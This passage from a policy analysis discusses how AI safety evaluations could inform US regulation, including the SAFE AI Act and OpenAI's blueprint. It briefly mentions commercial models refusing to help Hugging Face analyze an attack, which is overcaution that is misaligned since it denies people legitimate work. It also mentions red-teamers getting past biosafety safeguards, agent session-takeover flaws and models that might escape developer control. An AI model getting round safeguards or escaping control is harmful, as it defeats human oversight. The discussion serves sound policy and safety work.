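Tests can also find specific faults. In 2025 CAISI found two new security weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent that, combined with another attack, could let someone take over a user's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. The testing made the product safer even though it didn't produce an overall probability of disaster.

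Evaluators can also measure how much work an attack takes. Britain's AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that its experts needed 10 minutes to find a general way around one model's safeguards against biological misuse, but more than seven hours for a model released six months later. They still found a way around the safeguards of every system they tested. A regulator could use such results to require stronger safeguards than the previous year's, without claiming to know how likely an attack is.

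Evidence that a model lacks a dangerous capability can be convincing when the model is far from having it. If experts fine-tune the model, give it good tools and still can't get it through the early steps of a task, it probably won't complete the task for a novice. The evidence weakens as models get closer to the capability, and it holds only until someone finds a better way to use the model.

### Wait for better measurement, or start now?

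Khan writes that OpenAI's blueprint relies on methods that "do not yet exist", including ways to measure recursive self-improvement and loss of control. There isn't an agreed method even for testing whether AI can help someone with weapons. OpenAI would have CAISI develop the measurements later, with the companies it would measure. Khan warns that whoever defines the benchmark for self-improvement also decides what counts as dangerous, so companies could shape the law through its technical details.

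One response is to wait before writing a test into law. A bad test could mislead the public, and developers could train their models to pass it. It might also be hard to remove, because companies would have spent money complying with it and would prefer a test they know how to pass. This is a good argument against putting a numerical limit or a fixed list of benchmarks into a statute in 2027.

The lack of good measurement is a weaker argument for having no duties, because better measurement won't arrive by itself. Aviation regulators could derive their one-in-a-billion figure only because they had records of past accidents. AI regulators have few comparable records, and developers control most of the evidence. If Congress waits for better measurement before it requires incident reports and access for evaluators, that measurement will take longer to develop. Bullock similarly wants a federal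 agency to start building expertise before it needs it.

Several duties don't depend on a reliable estimate of catastrophic risk. Developers can report incidents and near misses, protect model weights, keep test records, and show that their test environments are isolated. Khan considers disclosure the easiest requirement to start with, since companies' reports, SB 53 and the EU's Code already provide templates. She recommends also specifying what the reports must contain and giving regulators the unredacted versions.

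Pass-or-fail limits could come later, when CAISI has methods that independent evaluators can reproduce. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs says the SAFE AI Act is "built to adapt as the technology changes", and the bill's 18-month delay would leave some time to develop those methods. But there's no reason to delay the simpler duties as long as the difficult ones.

Khan, like ARI, worries that preemption would override working state laws before the federal system could function.

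Starting now would still require a decision about how to treat models whose risk nobody can measure. If the law lets a developer proceed unless the government proves danger, the public is exposed to the dangers that poor tests miss. If the developer has to prove safety first, poor tests can hold back a model, which hurts the company and the people who would have benefited from it. This rule could become a near-total ban if no evidence were ever good enough. Broad safeguards can also obstruct legitimate work, as Hugging Face found when commercial models refused to help it analyze the attack.

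A reasonable compromise is to vary the burden of proof with the possible harm. A developer that couldn't rule out serious help with biological weapons would have to use strong safeguards, as Anthropic did with Opus 4, but could still release the model. For a model that might escape its developer's control, the government could require a safety case before the company used it internally. Khan suggests giving CAISI a limited extension if it runs out of time to review a model, instead of granting permission automatically as OpenAI proposed.
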